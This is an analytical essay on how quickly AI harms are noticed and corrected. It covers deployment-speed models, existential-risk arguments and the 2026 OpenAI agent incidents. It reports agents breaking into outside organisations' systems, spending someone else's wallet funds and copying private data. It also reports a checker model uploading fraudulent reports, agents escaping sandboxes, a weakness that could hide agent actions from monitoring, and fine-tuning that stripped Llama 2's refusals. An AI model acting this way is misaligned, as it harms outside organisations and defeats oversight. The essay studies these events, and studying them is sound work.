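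In one case from that list, an agent used someone else's digital wallet to pay for a task on 26 June, and OpenAI found out three months later, on 25 September, while reviewing the activity of older models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* explains that the wallet held test currency with no monetary value, so the owner lost practically nothing. The two critical cases were more serious. In one, an agent downloaded more than 147,000 rows of an organisation's private data.

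By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Its public list was incomplete. Outside researchers found undisclosed attacks on Australian government websites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico (Nolan, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, 2026). OpenAI may have told some of these organisations privately. A notice lets the recipient check its systems and decide whether to seek compensation, but it is not itself redress.

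Anthropic, like OpenAI, was affected. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April.

### Pausing training as a correction

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI corrected failures in a model built for long tasks partly by suspending staff access to it. Existing tests had missed the failures, which OpenAI then used to design new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company published that account on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

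Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on the same day OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. The company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

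In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the pause applied only to the latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, while the largest planned run stayed on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also entered four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

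Despite the summer pause, a research model again gained limited access to the internet in September, and around 20 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded in ways that nobody at the company had known about, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before they could harm anyone outside the company.

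Pausing is a sensible correction when a company does not fully understand a fault. The FAA similarly grounded the 787 before investigators had explained the battery fires. But the FAA decided when the 787 could fly again, whereas OpenAI judged for itself when training was safe to resume. Outsiders learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI safety, reported on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

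OpenAI's list includes an incident from 6 October, five days after training resumed, in which a model assigned to check other models' results tried to upload fraudulent reports. This was a different fault from breaking into another company, so it does not prove that the new barriers failed. The number of known incidents is also growing partly because OpenAI is searching harder for them. OpenAI seems to have improved most at noticing incidents quickly. It took months to find many of the intrusions from May and June, but it caught the September escape quickly enough to pause training within about a day.

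### Whether one company's faults are corrected sooner

The table gives the main dates for the four cases. It lists Grok separately from other image tools, and the attack on Hugging Face separately from the other intrusions.

| Case | First harm | Notice | Disclosure | Correction | Recurrence | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 29 April and 2 May | Rollback, 28–29 April | Not of this update; complaints about GPT-4o continued | None announced with the rollback |
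| Chatbots and young users (alleged) | November 2023, a death in Colorado | First lawsuit, October 2024 | Through the lawsuits | Company limits from late 2024; SB 243 in January 2026; ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 | Lawsuits allege later deaths | Character.AI settlements, January 2026, without a finding |
| Sexual images made with Grok | Late December 2025 | Within days | Images were public | X's restrictions, 9–14 January 2026 | Reuters obtained more in February | Victims can sue |
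| Sexual images made with any tool | 2017 | 2017 onwards | By victims and journalists | EU ban, 2 December 2026 | Nine of ten leading sites still open that day | Individual lawsuits |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026; warning signs in May | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | 16 and 21 July | Shutdown on 20 July, then a two-week training pause | Another escape in September | OpenAI notified Hugging Face |
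| Other intrusions by OpenAI's agents | Mostly May and June 2026 | Often August or September | September and October | New security controls and the same pauses | Possible further activity in September | Notices to over 100 organisations |

The flattering update fits the generalisation very well, and Grok fits it fairly well. Undressing tools fit its other half because anyone can copy them. Chatbots for young people fall in between. A handful of companies control the main products, but each had to decide for itself, and the first binding rule took about two years.

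When one company controls a system, it can make a change faster, but it may still be slow to notice a fault or to decide that the fault is worth correcting. OpenAI built and ran the agents that carried out the intrusions and could shut them down, yet many of the intrusions went unnoticed for two or three months. Facebook controlled the weight given to the angry reaction but took three years to remove it.

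OpenAI quickly decided to withdraw the flattering update because users disliked it and the old version was ready. It had less reason to hurry over the earlier GPT-4o, which some paying customers loved. Companies are likely to quickly fix faults that annoy their customers, but it may take a lawsuit or a regulator to correct faults that please customers or hurt only outsiders, such as website owners.

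Harms that involve many actors can take months to correct even if nobody resists. While testing its defences, OpenAI found that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a free data-compression tool that many other programs use. Brotli's maintainers had fixed the root cause in their source code in February 2026, before anyone knew the flaw was dangerous, but they had not released a new version. They released one only after OpenAI told them about the risk, and each program that includes Brotli then had to adopt it. The correction took most of a year to reach users, even though nobody was making money from the flaw or disputing the science.

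Most of the corrections stopped a particular fault without stopping others like it. OpenAI never restored the flattering update, and X ended the flood of images from Grok's public account. But Grok still made such images in private conversations, and OpenAI's repairs in early July kept its agents off the internet for only a few days. These cases became famous partly because the trouble continued, and companies have little reason to publish reports on faults they fix quickly and permanently. So these cases probably make corrections look less durable than they usually are.

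## How fast to deploy when harm is learned from use

OpenAI took five days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, while the European Union took about nine years to ban tools that make sexual deepfakes. A delay allows more harm when more people take up the technology in the meantime.

When the number of users doubles every d months, the total harm before correction is proportional to

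(d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1),

where L is the correction lag in months. The expression adds up the users at every moment between the first harm and the correction. If use doubles every 12 months, the last part comes to 2³ − 1 = 7 for a lag of three years and 2⁶ − 1 = 63 for a lag of six. So doubling the lag multiplies the harm by nine.

Slightly more than half of that harm comes in the sixth year, so cutting the lag from six years to five roughly halves the harm. The reduction is the same whether the year saved comes from noticing, attribution or the decision.

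### Why the doubling slows

Use cannot double forever. Suppose it doubles every year for three years and then stays at eight times its starting level. The first three years add about 10 user-years of exposure per original user, and the next three add 24. A six-year lag is only 3.4 times as harmful as a three-year lag. If use is level from the start, the six-year lag is twice as harmful.

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI figures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Each doubling took six to nine months. Growth has since slowed. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion by late September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. At that pace, doubling takes about 20 months, and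 three more doublings would take the total past the world's population.

Joining the reported user figures with straight lines gives a rough measure of exposure. If ChatGPT had contained a fault from November 2023 and OpenAI had corrected it after 18 months, exposure would have been about 0.4 billion user-years. If the correction had taken three years, exposure would have been about 1.7 billion user-years, or 4.5 times as much. It would have been 5.8 times as much if the number of users had doubled every eight months throughout, so saturation has slightly reduced the added exposure from a later correction and should reduce it more from now on.

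Use of generative AI as a whole is growing more slowly than use of ChatGPT did in its early years. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3%. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports an increase of 1.2 percentage points in the second half of 2025. Even at the faster of these rates, the share would take about two years to double. In the United Arab Emirates, the share is already 70.1%, which is too high to double.

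This is still fast by historical standards. Facebook needed about eight and a half years to get to a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. ChatGPT grew faster partly because far more people were online when it launched than when Facebook did.

The number of users is also an incomplete measure, because companies keep changing what the product does. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI began offering agents called dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. A dot is always on and acts without being prompted. It can sign in to websites with the user's permission, and some American subscribers can let it make purchases if they confirm each one. The harm per user could therefore rise even if nobody new subscribed.

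A new ChatGPT feature doesn't have to spread from person to person, because OpenAI can deliver it directly to existing users. The update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached them within two days. Harm from changes delivered this way grows only in proportion to the lag, but it affects hundreds of millions of people from the start.

### How many models arrive within one lag

Between March 2023 and August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, on average just under six months apart. The choice of releases is debatable, and including other companies' models would shorten the interval considerably.

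At OpenAI's pace, a company releases six leading models in three years. Three years is also the median time between the first report of harm and the first withdrawal for medicines launched after 1960. Seven years passed between Facebook's internal figures on extremist groups and Europeans gaining the right to a feed without profiling, enough time for about 14 models. Researchers who take two years to establish how a model affects people will therefore be describing one that most users no longer use. Some of their findings will apply to later models, but someone will have to check which ones do.

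Frequent releases also make correction easier in one way, since a developer can put a change into the next model without recalling anything. The change only helps people who move to the new model, and some ChatGPT users stayed with GPT-4o for months after GPT-5 came out.

Slower deployment would reduce the harm done during a lag of a given length, but it would also delay the benefits, and it might lengthen the lag if people discover harm only by using the technology. Economists have modeled this trade-off in several ways, and their advice differs mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

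### When time reveals the danger

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies learning by waiting, in which people find out about a technology's harms as time passes, even if its use doesn't spread. In the paper's model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, such as disinformation that damages democracy or a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks. If a disaster is coming, it has the same chance λ of striking each year. When it strikes, it does damage in every sector that uses the new technology, in proportion to how capable that technology has become.

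After a disaster, each sector has a chance η of being unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may not be able to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming. Each year without one is mildly good news, so μ falls:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Suppose that μ starts at 0.5 and λ is 0.05 a year, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance of 20 quiet years is e^(−0.05 × 20), or about 0.37, if a disaster is coming, and 1 if none is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a disaster is coming falls to 0.37 / (0.37 + 1), or about 0.27, after 20 quiet years, and to about 0.12 after 40.

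A sector should switch to the new technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck:

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

Here Qₙ and Qₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies, which grow at the rates gₙ and gₒ. α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, δ measures the damage it would do there, and ρ is the discount rate, which determines how much less future gains and losses count than present ones. The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by what the sector would lose. That loss is the old technology's entire output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

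As μ falls and the new technology pulls ahead, more sectors should switch, beginning with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

Acemoglu and Lensman show that a faster-improving technology can deserve slower adoption. Damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and a sector that cannot stop using the technology suffers that damage indefinitely. The present value of this damage is inversely proportional to ρ − gₙ, the gap between the discount rate and the technology's growth rate. With a discount rate of 4%, raising growth from 2.6% to 3.8% a year shrinks the gap from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, which makes the present value seven times as large. Waiting also gives up less, because the technology's benefits grow almost as fast as discounting shrinks them.

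In their worked example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, λ is 0.05, half of the sectors using the technology get stuck, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

This result depends heavily on the discount rate. The table shows the share of sectors that should have adopted the technology, calculated from Acemoglu and Lensman's formula at their discount rate of 4% and at 6%.

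| Discount rate | Technology's yearly growth | Adopted after 20 years | Adopted after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.6% | 3% | 78% |
| 4% | 3.8% | 5% | 30% |
| 6% | 2.6% | 27% | 100% |
| 6% | 3.8% | 69% | 100% |

At 6% the paradox disappears, and the faster-improving technology reaches every sector after about 24 years instead of 31. Acemoglu and Lensman also prove that faster improvement calls for more adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits. So rapid progress is a reason for slower adoption only if the possible damage is large, hard to escape and not too heavily discounted. They advise caution about their conclusions and say the numbers are hugely uncertain.

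Waiting looks attractive in this model partly because λ doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so a sector that waits learns as much as one that adopts it. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They leave learning from early use to future work.

They also assume that everyone notices the disaster as soon as it happens. With leaded petrol, that assumption would have been badly wrong. Somebody who put the chance of serious harm at 0.5 in 1923, with λ at 0.05, would have lowered it to 0.11 by 1965, after 42 years without convincing news of harm, even though lead was harming people the whole time. Years without news are reassuring only to the extent that somebody would have noticed the harm. If news of harm arrives only a fifth as often, so that λ in the belief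 equation is 0.01, 20 years without news reduce μ from 0.5 to just 0.45.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be profitable for a social media platform and disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxing use at a rate set for each sector would solve the problem. If that is impractical, they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk seems low enough.

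### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, changed the assumption about learning and gave nearly the opposite advice. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a draft of an article that appeared in 2025, studies learning by doing, in which people find out about a technology's harms by using it more widely.

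In each of his model's two periods, a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI, from not at all to fully. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share adopted, from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period but also does damage of 2 if AI is harmful. The second period counts 90% as much as the first, and the planner thinks AI is 60% likely to be harmful. Full adoption in the first period then has an expected value of 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2. But in the second period the planner can stop if AI has proved harmful and continue if it hasn't, which adds 0.9 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.36. The total is 0.16, compared with zero for never adopting, so it is worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is harmful.

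More generally, if adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully as long as

μ ≤ (1 + β)b / (D + βb),

where b is the benefit, D the damage and β the weight on the second period. In the example the limit is about 0.66. Without any chance to learn, it would be 0.5.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to live with whatever AI was adopted in the first period. The table shows the best level of adoption in that period for the same benefit and damage. (Two formulas in Gans's draft contain slips, so these figures come directly from the payoffs he describes.)

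| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| 52% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 60% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If adoption is irreversible, an optimist should hold back, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. But a mild pessimist should still adopt some AI, because good news would justify adopting much more later. Gans also shows that if a laboratory can detect the harm, there is no reason to adopt AI just to learn about it, and an optimist should delay if adoption is irreversible.

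Gans argues that laboratory tests are least informative when the harm depends on how people behave. Tests might show that students cheat with a chatbot, but miss how they eventually learn with it. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless at first but have broader effects once everyone uses it. The history of feeds supports him, since no laboratory test of Facebook's algorithm would have shown that political parties would respond by posting more negative messages.

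That history also counts against his other main assumption, that the more people use a technology, the more likely they are to discover its harm. Billions of people used engagement ranking, and researchers still disagree about its effects. Wider use creates more harm to observe but leaves fewer unexposed people for comparison, so after a certain point faster adoption could slow learning. In a random sample of a given size, the information from comparing users with non-users is roughly proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share who use the technology. It is greatest when half of them do, and about a fifth as large when 95% do.

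Some harms also take time to appear, no matter how many people are exposed. Having ten times as many builders work with asbestos in 1930 would not have revealed mesothelioma ten times sooner.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) calls for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, rather than releasing everything to everyone. This seems better advice than what follows from his model, since small experiments expose fewer people and leave a comparison group. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend a similar approach, in which the regulator first decides whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, and after a trial decides whether to release or withdraw it.

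Gans's planner adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. In the example, people in the second period benefit from information gained through harm to people in the first. A society that chooses to learn this way owes the first group redress. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) argues that holding companies liable after harm occurs often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Liability could provide that redress and make companies more careful, but only if victims can prove what harmed them and get a court to hear their case, as the Rohingya did not.

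### A speed limit that responds to evidence

People usually learn about a technology both from its use and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models the two kinds of learning together.

A company decides at each date how far to expand a technology that may turn out to be good or bad for society. It can stop expanding but can't scale back. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble than society because it captures an unusually large share of the gains or escapes part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly how the company learns or how much risk it will accept.

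Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows, and forbids the company to go faster. Below the limit, the company pays no tax or penalty. The regulator revises the limit as information arrives. For example, it might allow a new companion chatbot 100,000 users for six months, then raise the limit to a million only if no serious harm has appeared.

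They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee, meaning that no other policy does better when the regulator judges each one by how it performs with the most troublesome company the regulator could face.

In outline, the proof shows that no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own best plan, and that the speed limit always does at least as well as that plan. No policy can guarantee more because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case the regulator can't improve on its plan. Under the speed limit, a company that goes as fast as allowed is carrying out the plan. A company that goes more slowly does so even though it likes risk more than society does and would have paid nothing to go faster, so any evidence or doubt that holds it back is a good enough reason for society to want it to slow down.

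A tax might work better on average if the regulator knows the company well, but the speed limit works tolerably even if the regulator is wrong about the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if the technology can take only a finite number of sizes, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would always want to keep. This matters because a company that expects a rule to be relaxed may act on that expectation.

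Koh and Sanguanmoo add that slower expansion gives engineers and legislators time to make a harmful technology safer. Their result still holds if making it safer becomes harder as the technology grows.

The speed limit protects society when the regulator knows little about the company, but much less when it knows little about the harm. If nobody notices the harm, the regulator will raise the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight because more powerful systems "have not caused significant harm". By then several families had sued AI companies over their children's deaths, and OpenAI's agents were entering other organisations' systems, often without OpenAI noticing. A regulator that raised the limit whenever it had noticed no harm for three months might well have raised it that June.

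Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit, where to set it, and how to monitor and enforce it. For AI, it isn't even clear what to limit. A cap on users would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests. A cap on training might have, but it would not have stopped people from using Grok to undress strangers in photos.

### Which assumptions fit which harms

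The flattering update comes closest to Gans's reversible case, since use revealed the fault and OpenAI could restore the old version. But a trial with a few thousand users, rather than 500 million, could have revealed the fault if OpenAI had measured flattery.

The harm from apps that undress people in photographs was easy to predict, so there was little to learn from wider use. Releasing them was also irreversible because people copied the software. The same applies to any dangerous model whose weights a developer lets people download, so the argument for restrictions before release is strongest in these cases.

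Harm from companion chatbots takes both use and time to appear. A company that doubles its users in a month still can't observe what a year of intimate conversation does to a lonely teenager. Collecting that evidence requires limiting the number of users and following them for a long time, and an adaptive speed limit suits this well. Withdrawing a chatbot also becomes harder as users grow attached, so a company that could reverse adoption in the first month may not be able to in the twentieth. Doctors' loss of skill from relying on technology is a similar problem.

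None of the three models is a good guide to handling intrusions by AI agents until companies get better at noticing such intrusions. Better monitoring would help more than changing the speed of deployment, because it would shorten the lag and make months with no reported intrusions more informative. The models are also of little use for a failure that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

The models also leave out competition between countries and assume that a government can enforce its decisions. If most companies ignore a limit on deployment speed, it mainly slows those that obey it, which may be the more careful ones. Most of the leading undressing sites, for example, seemed to ignore the European Union's ban on its first day.

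Competition between countries weakens the case for a limit in one country alone, because a country that adopts AI slowly loses benefits, may fall behind militarily and can still suffer from what others release. But its citizens can also learn from harm abroad without suffering it themselves, so the country loses less by waiting than any of these models implies. Governments have made little use of that advantage in the past. For example, some kept harmful medicines on sale after others had withdrawn them.

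## Failures that cannot be corrected afterwards

A country can learn from a disaster abroad only if the disaster does not reach it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered disasters that would reach every country. He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that trial and error cannot work for such risks because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". People developed their habits for dealing with danger through experience with wild animals, epidemics, world wars and accidents such as Chernobyl, all of which left plenty of survivors. Tegmark later drew the same contrast, and even Wildavsky made an exception for errors that could spread into catastrophe.

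Bostrom's point is true almost by definition. It matters in practice only if some technology could cause such a failure and people could not discover the danger before the failure happened. People can sometimes check for such a danger by calculation. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their colleagues calculated that it would not.

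*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) imagines a planet whose inhabitants, unlike those physicists, would not know what to worry about. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out fires, and its sand is made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Nobody there has ever seen a fire. But if somebody produced a little oxygen and a strong spark, the magnesium would burn hot enough to release more oxygen from the air, and the fire could spread across the planet without a series of smaller fires coming first.

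Nielsen uses the planet to illustrate Bostrom's later hypothesis that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation very likely, unless governments become much better at policing and cooperating. He considers the question open but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. That is fair, but a danger nobody can describe gives little help in deciding which research to restrict.

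### Failures that stay hidden

People can also survive a failure and learn nothing because they don't notice it. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) gives the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors. Customers have as much trouble as before, but the executive no longer hears about it.

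Wentworth, who works on AI safety, thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI models, has the same flaw. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to earn better ratings. This removes faults that the raters notice and favours those they overlook.

The flattering version of GPT-4o partly fits his account, because the ratings that probably encouraged the flattery also helped to hide it from OpenAI's trial. But customers could detect it much more easily than the company's tests could.

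Wentworth concedes that organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century technology. Hidden faults therefore support only the moderate conclusion, unless a system is powerful enough for one of them to kill everyone.

A problem can go unnoticed even when nobody hides it, because nobody thinks to look for it. Suppose a woman asks an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and posts the plans online. She never asks whether someone could turn the generator into a bomb, so the model doesn't mention that it's possible. By the time anybody works this out, the plans have spread too widely to be withdrawn.

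She could ask the model what else to ask, but then she would have to judge its advice. Wentworth compares this to a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the enemy is performing a ritual that lets them see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which adviser is right, and testing the powder himself could kill him.

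Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. He thinks only decades of large-scale use could have revealed its harm. This is too kind to the people in charge, who had Henderson's warning in 1925 but left the research to the industry. Lead better illustrates another danger he raises, a technology that slowly makes people less intelligent or more aggressive. People harmed this way might also become worse at correcting the harm.

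He advises researchers to concentrate on situations in which trial and error fails, since humanity will probably survive the others anyway. That may be a good way to choose research topics, but it isn't evidence that trial and error is likely to fail.

### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks trial and error will fail for AI even if researchers notice every early fault. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". He and Nate Soares developed the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Kraus (2025) reviewed in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

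Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can test weak systems repeatedly and correct what goes wrong. But they argue that the same methods must then work on the first system strong enough to overpower everyone, in conditions that no earlier test could reproduce. A system that behaved well in every test may or may not behave well once it has that power.

Space engineers face a milder version of this problem. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* mocks the idea that an antenna for software updates makes a space probe easy to fix after launch. In 1982, controllers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars an update to improve its battery charging. The update overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna, and they never regained contact. Engineers have rescued other probes by radio, including Voyager 1 in 2024, but only because the radio link still worked. An AI system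 that resisted correction would be like a probe whose first fault was in its antenna.

Experience with weaker versions of a technology can mislead even experts. In March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll and expected an explosion of about six megatons. It reached 15 because one form of lithium in the fuel, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing, added to the explosion. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

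The scientists survived to correct their mistake, and most of what they had learned from earlier bombs still held. Even if Yudkowsky is right that the first truly dangerous AI system must not fail, earlier failures could still supply most of the knowledge needed to build it safely. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, examines whether developers could start with a fairly powerful system that accepts correction in familiar situations and improve it step by step until it always accepts correction. But it still calls trying to build a superintelligence of that kind reckless and likely to fail.

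OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports both sides. Its tests missed the failures of a model built for long tasks, as Yudkowsky would expect, but those failures were survivable and led to better tests.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the model's weights, other people can copy them and the company can never recall every copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them for anyone to download.

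Safeguards also offer little protection once a model's weights are public. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a published Llama 2 model to comply with most of the harmful requests it had refused.

A model that can't be recalled after release doesn't always cause irreversible harm. If a published model is good at finding security flaws, software companies can use it to find and fix their own. A laboratory that sells DNA can refuse a suspicious order no matter which model the customer consulted. Outsiders can also study a published model freely, which Facebook's critics could never do with its algorithm.

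These are good reasons to publish a model if other people can contain its misuse, but they are much weaker if the model makes attack far easier than defence. A developer who misjudges that balance cannot undo the release.

### Decline without an accident

The delay between a harm and its correction has no clear start when no single event counts as the first harm. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe such a process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to care what people want. Governments that live on oil revenue can already ignore their citizens more easily than governments that rely on taxes.

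On this account, each company that replaces its clerks and each ministry that automates its decisions may be acting sensibly, and those that refuse may fall behind. No AI system has to seize power. People who later want to reverse the process will need courts, elections and newspapers, which may by then depend on the same AI systems. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, had made a similar prediction to Gates in 2022.

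Wentworth quotes an earlier version of this worry from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In his scenario, for example, police forces become better at reducing reported crime than actual crime, and companies make more of their profits by manipulating customers. People notice and correct such distortions for a while, but eventually the systems become too complicated for anyone to do so, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

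This is plausible as a description of incentives, since Facebook's algorithm already optimised measures that differed from what its users wanted. It is less convincing as an account of an irreversible failure, because a slow change gives voters many years to object, and people who lose their jobs can still vote. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues holds only if AI replaces nearly all human work and people do not use their political power while they still have it.

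Dependence on AI could make people reluctant to use that power. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne warn of points of no return, after which AI is so much a part of private life, culture and the economy that resisting its further development becomes very hard. Users showed such dependence on a small scale when they protested against losing OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### The doomed climber

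Some philosophers have argued that safety measures could make a catastrophe worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her fall from higher up, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

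1. A serious AI failure will happen.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. One should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people adopt safety measures than if they don't.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to the very implausible conclusion that people should not adopt safety measures. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't become more dangerous over time.

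A numerical example shows how the argument works and where it is vulnerable. Suppose an AI failure would kill 10,000 people if it happened in the first year, and that this number doubles with each year the failure is delayed. Safety measures cut the annual chance of a failure from 75% to 60%.

| Chance of failure each year | Expected deaths if the first failure ends development | Expected deaths over five years if development continues regardless |
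|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15,000 | 232,500 |
| 60% | 30,000 | 186,000 |

If the first failure ends AI development, the safety measures double the expected number of deaths, because they postpone the failure until AI is more powerful. If development continues after it, the same measures save 46,500 lives. The second premise is therefore much more plausible if the first failure stops or slows later development, which did not happen with cars or leaded petrol even though they killed a great many people.

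Cappelen and colleagues consider several replies. An optimist denies the first premise, expecting safety to improve faster than danger grows. They answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices and, unlike destruction, requires precision, like hitting an ever smaller bullseye. They think using AI to improve safety would not be enough, because danger would sometimes outpace safety for a while, and one such period could be disastrous.

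Perfect safety is unlikely, but an optimist doesn't need it. If the chance of failure is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19%. If the yearly chance stays at 1%, a failure within a century is more likely than not. The disagreement is therefore about whether human fallibility keeps the yearly risk above some minimum.

Another reply is mitigation, which means limiting the damage from a failure, as a safety net would for the climber. Mitigation challenges the second premise, because a powerful system's failure need not be worse if people have prepared for it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation relies on the same fallible people, and that causing harm is easier than cancelling its effects. Mitigation could also encourage companies to develop AI faster. But they accept that some measures, such as handles fixed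 to the cliff, both prevent and soften a fall, and that these might be a great idea. Many real safety measures do both. For example, restricting what an AI agent can access makes a break-in less likely and limits the damage if one happens.

One reply, called holism, is that we should consider all the consequences and not only the first failure. A holist might say that people will learn from the first failure, or that the benefits of AI outweigh the risk. She might also point out that a smaller first disaster isn't always better. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and the police can save only the village. They should obviously save it, even though this makes the first attack larger.

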